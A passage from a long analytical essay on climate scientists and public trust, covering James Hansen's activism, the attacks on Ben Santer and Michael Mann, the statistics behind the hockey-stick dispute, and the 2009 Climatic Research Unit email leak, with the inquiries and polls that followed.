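Hansen came to believe that the world had to stop burning coal, and he said so in increasingly strong terms. In 2007 he told regulators in Iowa that coal trains could become "death trains", and compared them to boxcars on their way to crematoria. On 23 June 2008 he returned to Congress for a hearing marking the twentieth anniversary of his 1988 testimony, where Representative Edward Markey called him "a hero". He used the occasion to call for fossil-fuel executives to be tried for crimes against humanity and nature. That September he testified in England for six Greenpeace activists who had damaged a power station, and the jury acquitted them.

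Hansen moved from advocacy to activism while still running a government laboratory. On 23 June 2009, exactly 21 years after the Senate hearing, police in West Virginia arrested him at a protest against mountaintop removal, a method of mining coal by blasting away the tops of mountains. Police arrested him again outside the White House in 2010, 2011 and 2013, the last two times at protests against Keystone XL, a planned pipeline for oil from the Canadian tar sands.

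Hansen also lost the support of some allies. He favoured a carbon tax with the revenue shared equally among the public, and he attacked the rival system of tradable emission permits, including the bill that Markey sponsored in 2009. The economist Paul Krugman, who wanted strong climate policy, replied that he deferred to Hansen on the climate but that Hansen had made no effort to understand the economics of emissions. Some of the 47 interviewed climate scientists raised the same objection about expertise. On this view, Hansen is an authority on temperature records but has no special authority on how to design a carbon market. His support for nuclear power also put him at odds with many environmental groups.

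Hansen retired from NASA in April 2013, aged 72, after 46 years there. He wanted to take part in lawsuits against the government over climate change, which he could not easily do as a federal employee.

No known survey asked the same people about Hansen before and after an arrest, or tested whether his arrests changed their views of climate scientists in general. Later experiments on the effects of arrest used fictional scientists. The only evidence of how his peers saw him is the honours he received. The American Meteorological Society gave him its highest research medal in early 2009, before his first arrest. In 2017, after his last, Spain's BBVA Foundation announced that he would share its climate prize with Syukuro Manabe, the modeller who had put Hansen's charts on the projector in 1988. But prize committees mostly reward research, and Hansen had done his before he first blocked a road.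 His example therefore offered little guidance to the younger scientists who told Messling and colleagues that they were waiting to build a reputation first, because it didn't show what would happen if they did not wait.

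## Ben Santer and Michael Mann: attacks over published research, 1996 to 2006

Early in their careers, Ben Santer and Michael Mann stayed out of policy debates, but critics still accused both of distorting science. Santer, an atmospheric scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, faced the charge in 1996 over a chapter of an IPCC report. Mann, a climatologist then at the University of Virginia, faced it over a graph of past temperatures, in a dispute that reached Congress in 2005.

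### What they had said about policy

Neither man is known to have recommended a climate policy in public before the attacks began. Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, describe Santer as a quiet, private man whom other scientists knew mainly for his rigorous statistics. Schneider was sympathetic to Santer, having also worked on the IPCC report. But Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer, who accused Santer in the Wall Street Journal, did not quote any policy statement by him. In March 1997, after nine months of accusations, Santer still told a reporter that he was not there to suggest what should be done (Weir, *Global Storming*).

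The only hint to the contrary comes from his supporters. *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996), from the leaders of the American Meteorological Society and UCAR, praised him for taking "an appropriate role" in the larger debate about how to respond to climate change. The letter gives no example, and the phrase may refer to his replies to Seitz.

At a hearing in July 2003, a senator asked Mann to discuss policy. Mann declined, saying that he was not a specialist in public policy and did not think his testimony on it would be useful, as he recalled in the New York Times in 2014. When he and other scientists founded the blog RealClimate in December 2004, they committed to discussing only the science, not its political or economic implications.

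### The "discernible human influence"

In its second assessment, completed in 1995 and published in 1996, the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate." Hansen had said as much in 1988, speaking only for his own group, but the IPCC had not said it before. Government delegates approved the summary containing the statement word by word, and caveats made up about three-quarters of the paragraph in which it appeared.

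The new evidence came from fingerprints, climate scientists' term for the patterns of warming and cooling that different causes should produce. Models driven only by carbon dioxide had matched the temperature record badly, as critics such as Patrick Michaels had correctly pointed out. These models simulated about 1°C of warming over the century, twice what thermometers showed, and more warming in the northern hemisphere than in the southern. Modellers then added sulphate aerosols, tiny particles from burning coal and oil that cool the regions around them, mostly in the north. The simulated pattern now resembled the observed one, and the resemblance grew over the decades, as it should if human influence was growing.

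Edwards and Schneider estimated a roughly 10% chance that the pattern was random. Schneider also judged, from tree rings and other natural records, that the warming was 80 to 90% likely to have a cause other than natural variability. This was much more cautious than Hansen's 99%, and "balance of evidence" described it fairly.

### How chapter 8 changed after Madrid

Santer was the convening lead author of chapter 8, which contained this evidence. In November 1995 he presented it in Madrid to delegates from 96 countries. Saudi Arabia led the objections, and a Kenyan delegate moved to drop the chapter. The chairman set up a drafting group where the objectors could work out new wording with the scientists. Saudi Arabia sent no one to the group. The Kenyan delegate attended, listened for hours and then told the full meeting that he now supported the chapter.

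Santer revised the chapter in early December, with authorisation from John Houghton, co-chairman of the working group. He responded to comments made before and during the meeting, and removed a concluding summary because no other chapter had one. Nobody reviewed the revised text before the full IPCC accepted it in Rome later that month.

Edwards and Schneider conclude that the IPCC's rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after governments had accepted it. Governments *approve* the short summary line by line, and nobody may alter it afterward. They only *accept* the long chapters, which certifies that the authors have followed the drafting and review process. The rules told authors to respond to comments but did not say when a chapter became final, so Santer's claim that the rules required his changes was a little too strong. But the IPCC's chairmen confirmed, in *Reply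 to the Seitz, Singer, and Elsaesser letters* (1996), that the Madrid meeting had accepted the draft subject to modification, and none of the 96 countries challenged the result.

Critics also pointed to the American government's request, in its comments on the draft, that the authors "be prevailed upon to modify their text" after the discussion in Madrid. That was an unfortunate phrase for a government to use about scientists, but the request did not specify a conclusion, and the discussion took place in front of all the delegations.

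### Seitz's accusation and the replies

The Global Climate Coalition (1996), an energy industry lobby group, compared the October draft with the published chapter and called the differences "scientific cleansing". It sent its nine-page analysis to the press. *Energy Daily* and the *Washington Times* published articles based on it in May, as Santer (1996) told colleagues in an email on 3 June.

The charge became famous on 12 June, when Seitz repeated it in the Wall Street Journal. Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, chaired the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank sceptical of global warming. In *A Major Deception on Global Warming*, Seitz (1996) wrote that in more than 60 years in science he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". He said that someone had changed or deleted more than 15 sections of chapter 8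 after scientists had accepted it, and that Santer must presumably take the main responsibility. He quoted three deleted passages. According to two of them, no study had clearly attributed the observed changes to greenhouse gases or to human activity in general. According to the third, claims to have detected significant climate change would remain controversial until scientists knew more about natural variability.

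Seitz had not been in Madrid, and he did not contact Santer or the IPCC before publishing. Santer and some 40 other scientists replied that about a fifth of the published chapter dealt with uncertainties, including those in the deleted sentences. Its executive summary reached the same conclusion as the October draft, that the results "point towards a human influence on climate". The Journal printed their letter without the co-signers' names, and cut more than half of a second letter, from the IPCC's chairmen.

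Seitz was wrong about the procedure. He treated the October draft as the final version, but the meeting had accepted it on condition that the authors revise it. He did have a small point about the substance. An editorial in *Nature* called the lobby group's charges politically motivated and generally false, but found some evidence of "a subtle shift" in favour of the report's conclusions. The deleted sentences did not contradict those conclusions, because several suggestive studies can together support a claim that none of them establishes alone. Still, a reader who had seen the flat statement that no study had established the claim would probably have been less impressed. The IPCC could have avoided much of the trouble by circulating the final text. It added independent review editors for its next assessment.

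Santer spent most of that summer answering the charges instead of doing research, and wrote that they had also hurt his family.

### What the hockey stick showed

Thermometer records cover enough of the world to give a global average temperature for only about the last 150 years. For earlier periods, researchers use *proxies*, natural records that vary with temperature, such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. In 1998 Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes combined many proxies to estimate northern hemisphere temperatures over the past 600 years, and in 1999 they extended the estimate to 1,000 years.

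Mann and his colleagues condensed large groups of tree-ring series into a few *principal components*, weighted combinations that keep as much of the variation as possible. Then they worked out how the proxies related to twentieth-century thermometer readings, tested the relationship on nineteenth-century readings they had held back, and applied it to earlier centuries. The resulting temperature graph falls slowly from about the year 1000 to the middle of the nineteenth century and then rises steeply. The climatologist Jerry Mahlman named it the "hockey stick", according to Encyclopedia.pub. They concluded that the late twentieth century was warmer than any comparable period of the millennium, and that the 1990s were likely the warmest decade and 1998 the warmest year.

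The IPCC gave the graph a prominent place in its 2001 report. A record of past temperatures does not by itself show what caused the warming, but many people took the graph as proof that humans were responsible.

### Which criticisms held

Stephen McIntyre, who had worked in the mining industry, and the economist Ross McKitrick published critiques in 2003 and 2005. Their best-known objection was to how Mann's team calculated the principal components. The usual method is to subtract each series' average over its whole length before looking for shared variation, but Mann's team subtracted the average over the twentieth-century calibration period.

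The effect is easy to calculate. Let a series have average *μ* and variance *σ*² over its whole length, and average *c* in the calibration period. Its mean squared distance from *c* is

*σ*² + (*μ* − *c*)².

Two series can each have a variance of 1 and still get different weights. If the first has the same average in the twentieth century as over its whole length, the method counts its total variation as 1. If the second has a twentieth-century average one unit higher than its overall average, its total is 1 + 1² = 2. The method treats the second as having twice as much variation to explain and gives it more weight. As a result, the leading component tends to bend in the twentieth century. A series with a downward shift has the same effect, because the method can flip it over.

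The National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) confirmed this with a simulation. The committee generated 50 random series of 600 values with no common signal and centred each one on its last 100 values. Over five runs, the leading component tended to show a trend that the series did not share.

McIntyre and McKitrick were right that the method was flawed, but the flaw had little effect on the result. Other researchers had reconstructed hemispheric temperatures without principal components and obtained broadly similar curves. A principal component is also only an input to the reconstruction, and later steps can give it little weight if it does not match the thermometer records.

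Their objection to the choice of data mattered more. For the centuries before 1500, the 1999 reconstruction depended heavily on trees from the Great Basin in the western United States, particularly bristlecone pines. The committee considered this a weakness because an estimate for a whole hemisphere should not depend so much on one region.

They also criticised the test on nineteenth-century readings. Mann's team had used a statistic that compares the reconstruction's errors with the errors from always guessing the twentieth-century average. Because the nineteenth century was colder, a reconstruction can pass by getting that difference right even if it misses most of the rises and falls in temperature. The committee called this test a minimum requirement and found that published reconstructions had larger uncertainties than reported.

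### Barton's letters and the two reports

On 23 June 2005 Joe Barton, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and his colleague Ed Whitfield wrote to Mann, Bradley and Hughes. A week later Waxman (2005), a Democrat on the committee, complained to Barton that the letters asked about "all financial support" the three scientists had ever received and about the data archives for every study they had published. The data request covered hundreds of studies, according to the Chronicle of Higher Education's *Demand for Their Data on Climate Chills Scientists* (2005).

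Barton had some reason to ask about data, since critics had complained that they could not get what they needed to repeat the analysis. The National Research Council later agreed that researchers should share published data fully and explain their methods clearly. But a scientist's lifetime funding has no bearing on whether a graph is correct. Another Republican, House Science Committee chairman Sherwood Boehlert, wrote Barton a response that the American Institute of Physics called angry and unprecedented. During the same years, NASA's press office was restricting Hansen, who by then did recommend policies.

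Each chairman got a separate report. Boehlert asked the National Research Council to assess what scientists knew about past temperatures. Its committee of 12 included John Christy, a prominent climate sceptic, and Robert Dickinson, who had signed the letter defending Santer. In June 2006 the committee expressed high confidence that the last few decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period in the preceding 400 years. It had less confidence about the years from 900 to 1600 and very little about earlier years. It found Mann's main conclusion about the millennium "plausible", but had even less confidence in his claims about the 1990s and 1998.

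Three statisticians, Wegman, Scott and Said (2006), published Barton's report in July as *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the ‘Hockey Stick’ Global Climate Reconstruction*. They found that McIntyre and McKitrick's critique was valid and that Mann's analysis could not support his claims about the warmest decade and year. They also argued that Mann had co-written papers with so many others in the field that the studies agreeing with him were less independent than they seemed.

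The reports differed less than their sponsors did. At the hearings recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Questions Surrounding the 'Hockey Stick' Temperature Studies* (2006), Gerald North, who had chaired the National Research Council's committee, said he did not dispute Wegman's criticism of the method. Wegman held that a wrong method is bad science even when the answer is correct. That is a reasonable standard for judging a paper, but it doesn't show how warm the Middle Ages were. The Wall Street Journal's *Hockey Stick Hokum* ignored the difference between a flawed method and a wrong answer when it declared there was no reason to believe the graph was right.

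Mashey's *Strange Scholarship in the Wegman Report* (2010), a hostile critique, found that a member of Barton's staff had supplied much of the source material for Wegman's report. In 2011 a journal retracted a paper based on the report's co-authorship study because of plagiarism. Neither problem affects the mathematics of the centring error, which the National Research Council had confirmed separately.

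Mann and others followed several of the council's suggestions in *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations* (2008), which used far more proxies. They found that recent warmth in the northern hemisphere was unusual for at least the past 1,300 years, whether or not they included tree-ring data. These results supported the original paper's main conclusion, though that paper had stated it with too much confidence.

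### Did neutrality make any difference?

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that such attacks follow from a finding's policy implications, whatever the scientist does. They traced a small group of physicists, including Seitz and Singer, through disputes over tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. In each case the physicists stressed doubt about findings that might lead to regulation. Oreskes and Conway attributed this mainly to a belief in free markets, hardened by the Cold War. They also noted that the Reagan White House, working with William Nierenberg, did alter a scientific summary for political reasons, in a 1983 review of acid rain. Nierenberg later co-founded the Marshall Institute with Seitz.

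Santer's case fits this account well. Seitz warned in his article that IPCC reports might lead to carbon taxes. The dispute broke out weeks before a climate conference in Geneva, where Timothy Wirth, by then a State Department official, cited the IPCC's report when he announced that the United States would support binding targets. In *Prof Ben Santer*, a January 2026 interview with Carbon Brief, Santer said that energy companies had seen the finding as a threat to their business and had gone after him because he was the chapter's lead author, rather than out of personal animus.

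The account fits McIntyre and McKitrick less well, because much of what they said was correct. A critic's motives may explain which paper he chose to examine, but readers still have to check whether he found a mistake.

A second reading is that earlier advocacy by other climate scientists had made the charges easier to believe. *Of loaded dice and heated arguments* (O'Donnell, 2000) traces the public debate back to Hansen's 1988 testimony. In March 1996, three months before Seitz's article, Julian Simon had attributed an invented quotation about stretching the truth to Schneider, who had been in the Madrid drafting group. A reader who remembered the testimony or the quotation might well have found political tampering believable. Yet Seitz mentioned no scientist's advocacy, which is odd if it would have strengthened his case. Singer did complain that "politicians and activists" who wanted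 international controls on energy use were trying to marginalise scientific critics, but he named no climate scientist among them. He accused IPCC officials of misusing the work of respected scientists, which is a different charge from advocacy.

Both readings can be true, since the first explains why critics attack and the second explains why an audience believes the critics. The two cases show that scientists who avoid policy can still be attacked. They don't show whether avoiding policy lowers the risk, because both men are well known for having been attacked. Oreskes and Conway's other examples have the same limitation.

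To test the first reading, researchers could collect many findings that threatened an industry and similar ones that did not, record what the scientists had said about policy beforehand, and count the accusations of bias. If Oreskes and Conway are right, the threat to industry should predict accusations, and earlier advocacy should add little to the prediction. An experiment could test the second reading. All participants would read the same charge of tampering against a scientist who has never recommended a policy, but half would first read about a colleague in the same field who campaigns. If that half believed the charge more often, the colleague's advocacy would have reduced the neutral scientist's credibility, which is the spillover that Edwards feared.

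A study of whether advocacy provokes attacks would have to record what scientists said before they were attacked, because attacks can turn scientists into public figures. Santer now argues that "really bad stuff happens" when scientists stay silent. Mann, whose correspondence was among the emails leaked in 2009, became one of the best-known campaigners in the field. Someone who looked only at their later careers could easily conclude that their advocacy had provoked the attacks.

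## The 2009 leaked emails and their effect on trust

In November 2009 someone published more than 1,000 private emails from the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia. Mann had written 140 of them and Santer 51. Critics read the emails as proof that climate scientists had rigged data, kept rivals out of journals and evaded the law, and they called the affair "Climategate". Several inquiries cleared the scientists of dishonesty but found that they had been too secretive. Pollsters measured trust within weeks, which nobody had done after Hansen's testimony or the attack on Santer. They disagreed about whether it had changed.

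### What came out, and when

*The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010) put CRU's staff at about 16, most of them doctoral students and junior researchers. The unit produced one of the main records of land temperature since 1850 and estimated earlier temperatures from tree rings. The IPCC relied on both.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010) describes the sequence of events. An unknown person copied about 160 megabytes from a server, including more than 1,000 emails and 3,000 other documents. On the evening of 17 November, an anonymous comment on a sceptical blog, The Air Vent, announced the release of what it called "a random selection" of the files. By 20 November, newspapers around the world were reporting the story. On 24 November, the university said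 it would not accept the resignation of CRU's director, Phil Jones, but on 1 December he stepped aside while an inquiry took place.

The United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen opened on 7 December, and speakers there often referred to the emails. The summit ended without a binding treaty, though the negotiations had been in trouble before the emails appeared. In Washington, Senator James Inhofe called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) reports that Jones and Mann received death threats and that Jones later said he had thought of suicide.

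The leaked files were probably not a random selection. They made up less than 0.3% of those on the server, and Russell's team presumed that someone had picked them to support a viewpoint. The team tried to search the rest but largely failed, because the archive was so big and the police were still investigating. So although the messages are good evidence of what some scientists wrote on particular days, it is hard to judge from them how those scientists usually behaved.

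### "Hide the decline"

Jones sent the most famous email on 16 November 1999, while preparing a graph of temperatures over the past thousand years for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency. He told colleagues he had just completed "Mike's Nature trick" of adding real temperatures to each series for the last 20 years, and from 1961 for Keith's "to hide the decline". Mike was Mann, who had published the first hockey-stick paper in *Nature*, and Keith was Keith Briffa, a tree-ring specialist at CRU.

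The decline was in Briffa's tree-ring series, though many people took it to be a fall in global temperature. Thermometers showed no such fall, and 1998 had just been the warmest year on record. Briffa estimated past temperatures from the density of the wood in each ring, because trees in cold northern forests form denser wood in warm summers. From the late nineteenth century until about 1960, the density closely followed thermometer readings. After that, temperatures rose but the density did not, for reasons researchers did not fully understand. Specialists call this mismatch *divergence*. Jones ended Briffa's series at 1960 and continued the line with thermometer readings, so that a single curve climbed to the present.

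Jones told Russell's team that he had written in haste to people who knew the data, and that "trick" meant the best way of doing something. He thought it was right to leave out tree-ring data that had gone wrong if the purpose was to show the most likely course of temperature. CRU had discussed divergence openly, including in a 1998 paper in *Nature*. McIntyre, a longtime critic of Mann, replied that the method wasn't clever and that it simply deleted inconvenient data.

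Lord Lawson, a former chancellor of the exchequer who chaired the sceptical Global Warming Policy Foundation, told the Commons committee that he accepted Jones's explanation of "trick", but he still called the treatment of the data reprehensible. He argued that if tree-ring data did not match thermometer readings, a normal person would wonder whether the tree rings were reliable at all.

That is a stronger objection than the complaint about the word. A reconstruction is useful only if tree rings tracked temperature before thermometers existed. If they failed to register the warmth after 1960, they may also have failed to register warmth in the Middle Ages, which would make the present look more unusual than it is. A specialist could find the problem in Briffa's papers, but someone who saw only the WMO's graph could not, because Jones had removed the one stretch where the tree rings and thermometers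 disagreed.

The Commons committee called the phrase shorthand for "discarding data known to be erroneous". This is too kind, since the density measurements were sound and only their link to temperature had failed. Russell and colleagues were more accurate. They found nothing wrong in principle with cutting off a series or joining two kinds of data, but said that Jones should have made it plain in the caption or the text. They judged the WMO's graph misleading, given how famous such graphs became. Schmidt and Mann disputed in a RealClimate post that it had ever been iconic. Whether it was matters little, because a caption should be accurate even if few people read it.

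### Journals and the IPCC

In July 2004 Jones wrote to Mann about two papers he thought were bad, one of them by Ross McKitrick and Patrick Michaels. He said he and a colleague would keep both out of the next IPCC report somehow, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is!"

Jones told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that he had only been commenting on papers already in print. The committee accepted this and said that nobody should criticise academics for informal comments on papers. But Jones was a coordinating lead author of the 2007 IPCC report, and an author who promises to exclude a published paper is doing more than commenting. His better defence is that the report did cite McKitrick and Michaels, though it disputed their findings. Russell and colleagues also consulted the IPCC's review editors and concluded that Jones was one of a large group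 and could not decide the wording by himself.

Another set of emails concerned the journal *Climate Research*, which in 2003 published a paper by Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas challenging the hockey stick. Mann, Jones and others published rebuttals, and scientists asked how the paper had passed peer review. Members of the editorial board resigned, and Chris de Freitas, the editor who had handled the paper, eventually resigned too. Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen, who edited the journal *Energy & Environment*, complained that Jones had tried to pressure her university department. Jones said he was only answering a complaint she had made about him.

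Russell's team examined three such cases in detail and found no evidence that anyone had subverted peer review. It commissioned a paper on the subject from Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*, and concluded that fierce argument is common in contested fields and does not usually threaten what journals publish. That conclusion is reasonable about the tone of the emails but less reassuring about the 2004 message, in which Jones stated an intention and the only obstacle was the size of the committee.

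### Requests for data

The messages about freedom of information are the hardest to defend. Britain's Freedom of Information Act came into force on 1 January 2005 and gave the public a right to see material held by universities. A month later Jones wrote to Mann that if their critics ever heard of the Act, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone." Jones also asked another critic who wanted his data why he should hand it over "when your aim is to try and find something wrong with it", although scientists are supposed to check each other's work by looking for errors.

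In May 2008 David Holland, a persistent critic of the IPCC, asked the university for correspondence about its 2007 report. Later that month Jones asked Mann to delete any emails he had exchanged with Briffa about the report, and said that Briffa and two others would do the same. The Freedom of Information Act makes it an offence to destroy information in order to prevent its disclosure. The deputy information commissioner, Graham Smith, said in January 2010 that the university had not dealt with Holland's requests properly, but that the six-month limit for prosecution had passed.

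The committee found "prima facie evidence" that CRU had broken the law, meaning there was a case to answer. It also criticised Smith's office for telling the press more than it could support before it had investigated. It blamed much of the failure on the university, which had helped CRU resist requests from people it regarded as sceptics.

Jones had some reasons for refusing. Several national weather services had supplied data on condition that CRU did not pass it on, and data from about 90% of the stations were available from other sources. Requests multiplied in 2009, and he believed many came from people who only wanted to undermine his work. The committee sympathised with him about these requests. It found that keeping code and raw data private was normal in climate science at the time, but said the field should change.

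The secrecy protected very little. Russell's team downloaded station data from public sources, calculated the temperature trend itself, and got much the same result whichever stations it chose. Two American groups had obtained similar results with their own methods, though partly from the same stations. Two satellite records, which don't use station data, also agreed.

### What the inquiries examined

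| Inquiry | What it examined | On honesty | On openness and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons committee, March 2010 | Access to data, the disputed emails, freedom of information | No systematic attempt to mislead | A culture of non-disclosure; climate scientists should publish raw data and code |
| Panel under Lord Oxburgh, April 2010 | Eleven of CRU's published papers | No deliberate malpractice | CRU should have worked more closely with statisticians |
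| Review under Sir Muir Russell, July 2010 | The conduct of CRU's scientists | "Rigour and honesty" not in doubt | A consistent failure to show the proper degree of openness |
| Penn State University, February to July 2010 | Four charges against Mann | Cleared on all four | Careless in sharing other people's unpublished papers |

The US Environmental Protection Agency examined the emails because opponents of its plans to regulate greenhouse gases had cited them. It found no evidence that scientists had conspired to manipulate data for the IPCC, according to Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*. In 2011, the Commerce Department's inspector general reported no evidence in the emails that NOAA, the government's climate agency, had manipulated data. The National Science Foundation's inspector general closed a case on Mann the same year without finding misconduct.

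These findings are narrower than supporters sometimes claim. Russell's team expressly gave no opinion on whether CRU's science was right, and the Commons committee said it was not holding an inquiry into global warming. The findings on honesty are also separate from those on openness. The inquiries concluded, roughly, that Jones had reported his results truthfully but refused to let others check them.

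The fullest attack on the inquiries came from Lawson's foundation. Montford (2010), in *The Climategate Inquiries*, called them rushed and one-sided:

- The Commons committee held a single hearing before a general election, did not invite CRU's main critics to speak, and had only four of its fourteen members present when it approved its report.
- The university chose the papers that Oxburgh's panel read, apparently with Jones's approval, although the panel said it had taken advice from the Royal Society.
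- One member of Russell's team had worked at the University of East Anglia for 18 years. The team interviewed no critics, Russell himself missed the session with Jones, and nobody asked witnesses whether they had deleted emails.

Russell's team replied that the critics had no right to a hearing because it was making findings only about the university's staff, and that it had read about 100 written submissions. That is procedurally fair, but someone who knew the data well might have suggested better questions, and a panel that lets the accused help choose the evidence will not persuade many doubters. The omission about deleted emails is the most serious because it concerned a possible crime. Russell's report said only that emails "might have been deleted".

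UK Parliament's *Report published* (2011) records that a new Commons committee reviewed the two university inquiries after the election. The committee shared the concern about deletion and found that Russell had not fully investigated it, but did not ask for another inquiry. According to Carbon Brief's *'Time to move on'* (2011), CRU was by then hiring staff to put more than 20 years of data in one public place.

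Montford's objections do not show that the inquiries got the main question wrong, and he states that his report implies nobody's guilt or innocence. But the objections help explain why the inquiries failed to restore trust among people who had lost it. Some who accepted the science were uneasy too. The climatologist Hans von Storch said that inquiries such as the British ones had swept things under the carpet and "blew an opportunity to restore trust". The environmental columnist George Monbiot had called for Jones's resignation in 2009. In *Filth and Fury* (Monbiot, July 2010), he decided that on balance he had been wrong and that Jones should stay, "but only just".

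### Who said they had lost trust

Leiserowitz and colleagues surveyed 2,164 American adults in the autumn of 2008. Between 24 December 2009 and early January 2010, they surveyed another 1,001 from the same nationally representative online panel and added questions about the emails. Only 29% had heard of the story, and about a quarter of all respondents had followed it at least a little.

Of these followers, 53% said the story had given them less trust in climate scientists, 43% reported no change, and 5% said it had given them more. The sample included only 236 followers, so each figure could be off by about six points. Among them, 80% of conservatives reported less trust, compared with 9% of liberals. An individualistic outlook, which tends to go with opposition to government action, predicted the loss of trust even better than conservatism did.

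The researchers attributed this to *motivated reasoning*, the habit of accepting evidence that suits us and searching for faults in the rest. The emails were ambiguous enough for both sides to see what they expected.

The share of all adults who said they had lost trust follows from these figures. Of the 29% who had heard the story, 84% had followed it at least a little, so the share is

0.29 × 0.84 × 0.53 ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

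Between the two surveys, the proportion of Americans who trusted scientists as a source of information on global warming fell from 83% to 74%. The 13% who said the emails had reduced their trust do not necessarily account for this fall, because it reflects only movement from trusting scientists to distrusting them. A conservative who already distrusted scientists in 2008 could truthfully report a further loss of trust without changing the total. For the emails to explain the whole fall, about nine of every 13 people who reported a loss would have had to move from trust to distrust. This is possible, but the surveys cannot confirm it because they did not interview the same people twice.

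To answer the question, people also had to work out what had changed their minds, which most of us do badly. Someone who had never liked climate scientists could use the question just to express that dislike.

Much else happened in those 14 months. Unemployment rose from 6.6% to about 10%, and people worry less about the climate when they are worried about their jobs. A Democratic president who wanted climate legislation took office, and the issue became more partisan. Newspaper coverage of global warming had fallen to about a third of its 2007 peak before the summit, and December brought record snow to the Southeast. Other polls had found belief in global warming falling as early as the spring of 2009, months before the emails leaked. Leiserowitz and colleagues acknowledge all this and conclude that the emails deepened a decline that was already under way.

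### The television weather forecasters

Many Americans learn about the climate from weather forecasters. *"Climategate" Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists* (Maibach, Witte and Wilson, 2011) reports a January and February 2010 survey of 571 forecasters, about 42% of those approached. Of these, 82% had heard of the emails, a far larger share than among the public.

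The main question measured belief in global warming rather than trust. Among those who had followed the story, 42% said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening, 56% said it had no influence, and 2% said it had made them more certain that warming was happening. The answers again divided along political lines, with 57% of conservatives and 15% of liberals becoming more doubtful. Professional qualifications made no measurable difference.

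A quarter of the forecasters who thought the world was warming still said the story had made them more certain that it was not warming. The damage therefore went beyond people who had always rejected the science, although the question did not measure whether anyone had changed their mind.

Forecasters who had followed the story rated their trust in climate scientists at an average of 2.8 out of 4, compared with 3.2 among those who had not. Maibach and colleagues warn that this gap may have existed beforehand, since people who distrust scientists have more reason to follow a scandal about them. They also found that followers had less trust in political leaders and the mainstream news media. The emails are unlikely to have reduced trust in politicians, so at least part of the gap probably reflects who chose to read about the affair.

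### Why Jon Krosnick found little change

Jon Krosnick, a political scientist at Stanford, had been asking Americans for years how much they trusted "the things that scientists say about the environment". The share who answered "a moderate amount" or more was 68% in 2008 and 70% in November 2009, and he concluded that the emails had made no meaningful difference (Shwartz, *Majority of Americans continue to believe that global warming is real* (2010)).

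The 2009 poll was taken too early to support that conclusion. Interviewers began calling on 17 November, the day of the blog comment, and finished on 29 November, when newspapers had been covering the story for barely a week. A *Washington Post* and ABC News poll asked the same question about two weeks later, and Leiserowitz and colleagues mention in a note that trust was 11% lower there. Some of that drop may reflect differences between pollsters, but it coincided with news coverage of the emails.

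Krosnick's next survey is much better evidence. Interviewers questioned 1,000 adults in the first week of June 2010, and 71% had at least moderate trust. *Large majority of Americans still believe in global warming, Stanford poll finds* (2010) reports that only 9% both knew of the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists should not be trusted. About a third remembered hearing of the affair, and 71% of those could recall no details. In Stanford University's series of surveys, the share with at least moderate trust was 72% at the start in 2006 and 74% in 2020. If trust dropped that December, it had recovered within six months.

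Repeating the same question across polls avoids asking people to explain themselves, but this question has limitations. With about 1,000 people in each poll, the margin of error on the difference between two polls is roughly four points, so a lasting loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. The results also don't change when someone goes from trusting scientists "completely" to trusting them "a moderate amount". And the question covers every scientist who talks about the environment, including those who study rivers or birds.

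The two research teams' results differ less than their headlines suggest. In the winter, about 13% of adults told Leiserowitz and colleagues that they had lost trust, and in June, Krosnick found that 9% held the emails against climate scientists. The percentages come from different questions, but both describe a fairly small group. The 53% figure sounds much worse because it excludes the three-quarters of the country that had not followed the story.

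### How long people paid attention

William Anderegg of Princeton and Gregory Goldsmith of Oxford used Google searches to measure how quickly the public lost interest in the leaked emails. *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (Kelly, 2014) reports that searches for "climategate" halved every six days and were at 10% of their peak after 22 days. Searches about the golfer Tiger Woods's extramarital affair, which was in the news at the same time, fell at the same rate but were far more numerous.

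Anderegg and Goldsmith used searches for "global warming hoax" to measure doubt rather than curiosity. These searches jumped when the emails came out and soon fell back. They were higher in the year before the release than in the year after, and more common in Republican states.

Search data don't depend on people's willingness to answer a pollster. But someone who has firmly decided that climate scientists are frauds may have no reason to search for the subject again. The study is therefore strong evidence that attention was brief, but weaker evidence that opinions returned to where they had been. It does fit Krosnick's survey of June 2010. A small minority remained interested in the story much longer, and Lewandowsky (2014), in *Conspiratory fascination versus public interest*, contrasted the short burst of public interest with sceptics' lasting preoccupation.

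Anderegg and Goldsmith also found that searches about climate change in general had been falling since 2007. Anderegg pointed to the recession, while Myron Ebell of the Competitive Enterprise Institute blamed the scientists' side, saying that "alarmists" had turned people off by hyping their claims (Competitive Enterprise Institute, *Public interest in climate change declining, but unaffected by recent scandals*). Ebell's is one of the few claims in the affair that advocacy itself had done harm, but a fall in searches cannot show whether people had tired of exaggeration or of the subject.

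### Taking sides in private

Critics accused Jones and his colleagues of taking a side in private and using their positions as authors, reviewers and keepers of data to help it. De Freitas had made this complaint in a 2003 email, writing that CRU was not "particularly well known for impartial views on the climate change debate". Very little of the dispute was about policy. Critics did not accuse Jones of campaigning for a carbon tax, and in a leaked July 2005 email to the sceptical climatologist John Christy, he wrote that he was not political.

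The emails mostly show scientists defending a conclusion about past temperatures, and defending each other, against people they disliked. Russell and colleagues thought this loyalty might have blinded some at CRU to criticisms that had merit. This behavior differs from that of Pielke's "stealth issue advocate", who argues for a policy while posing as neutral.

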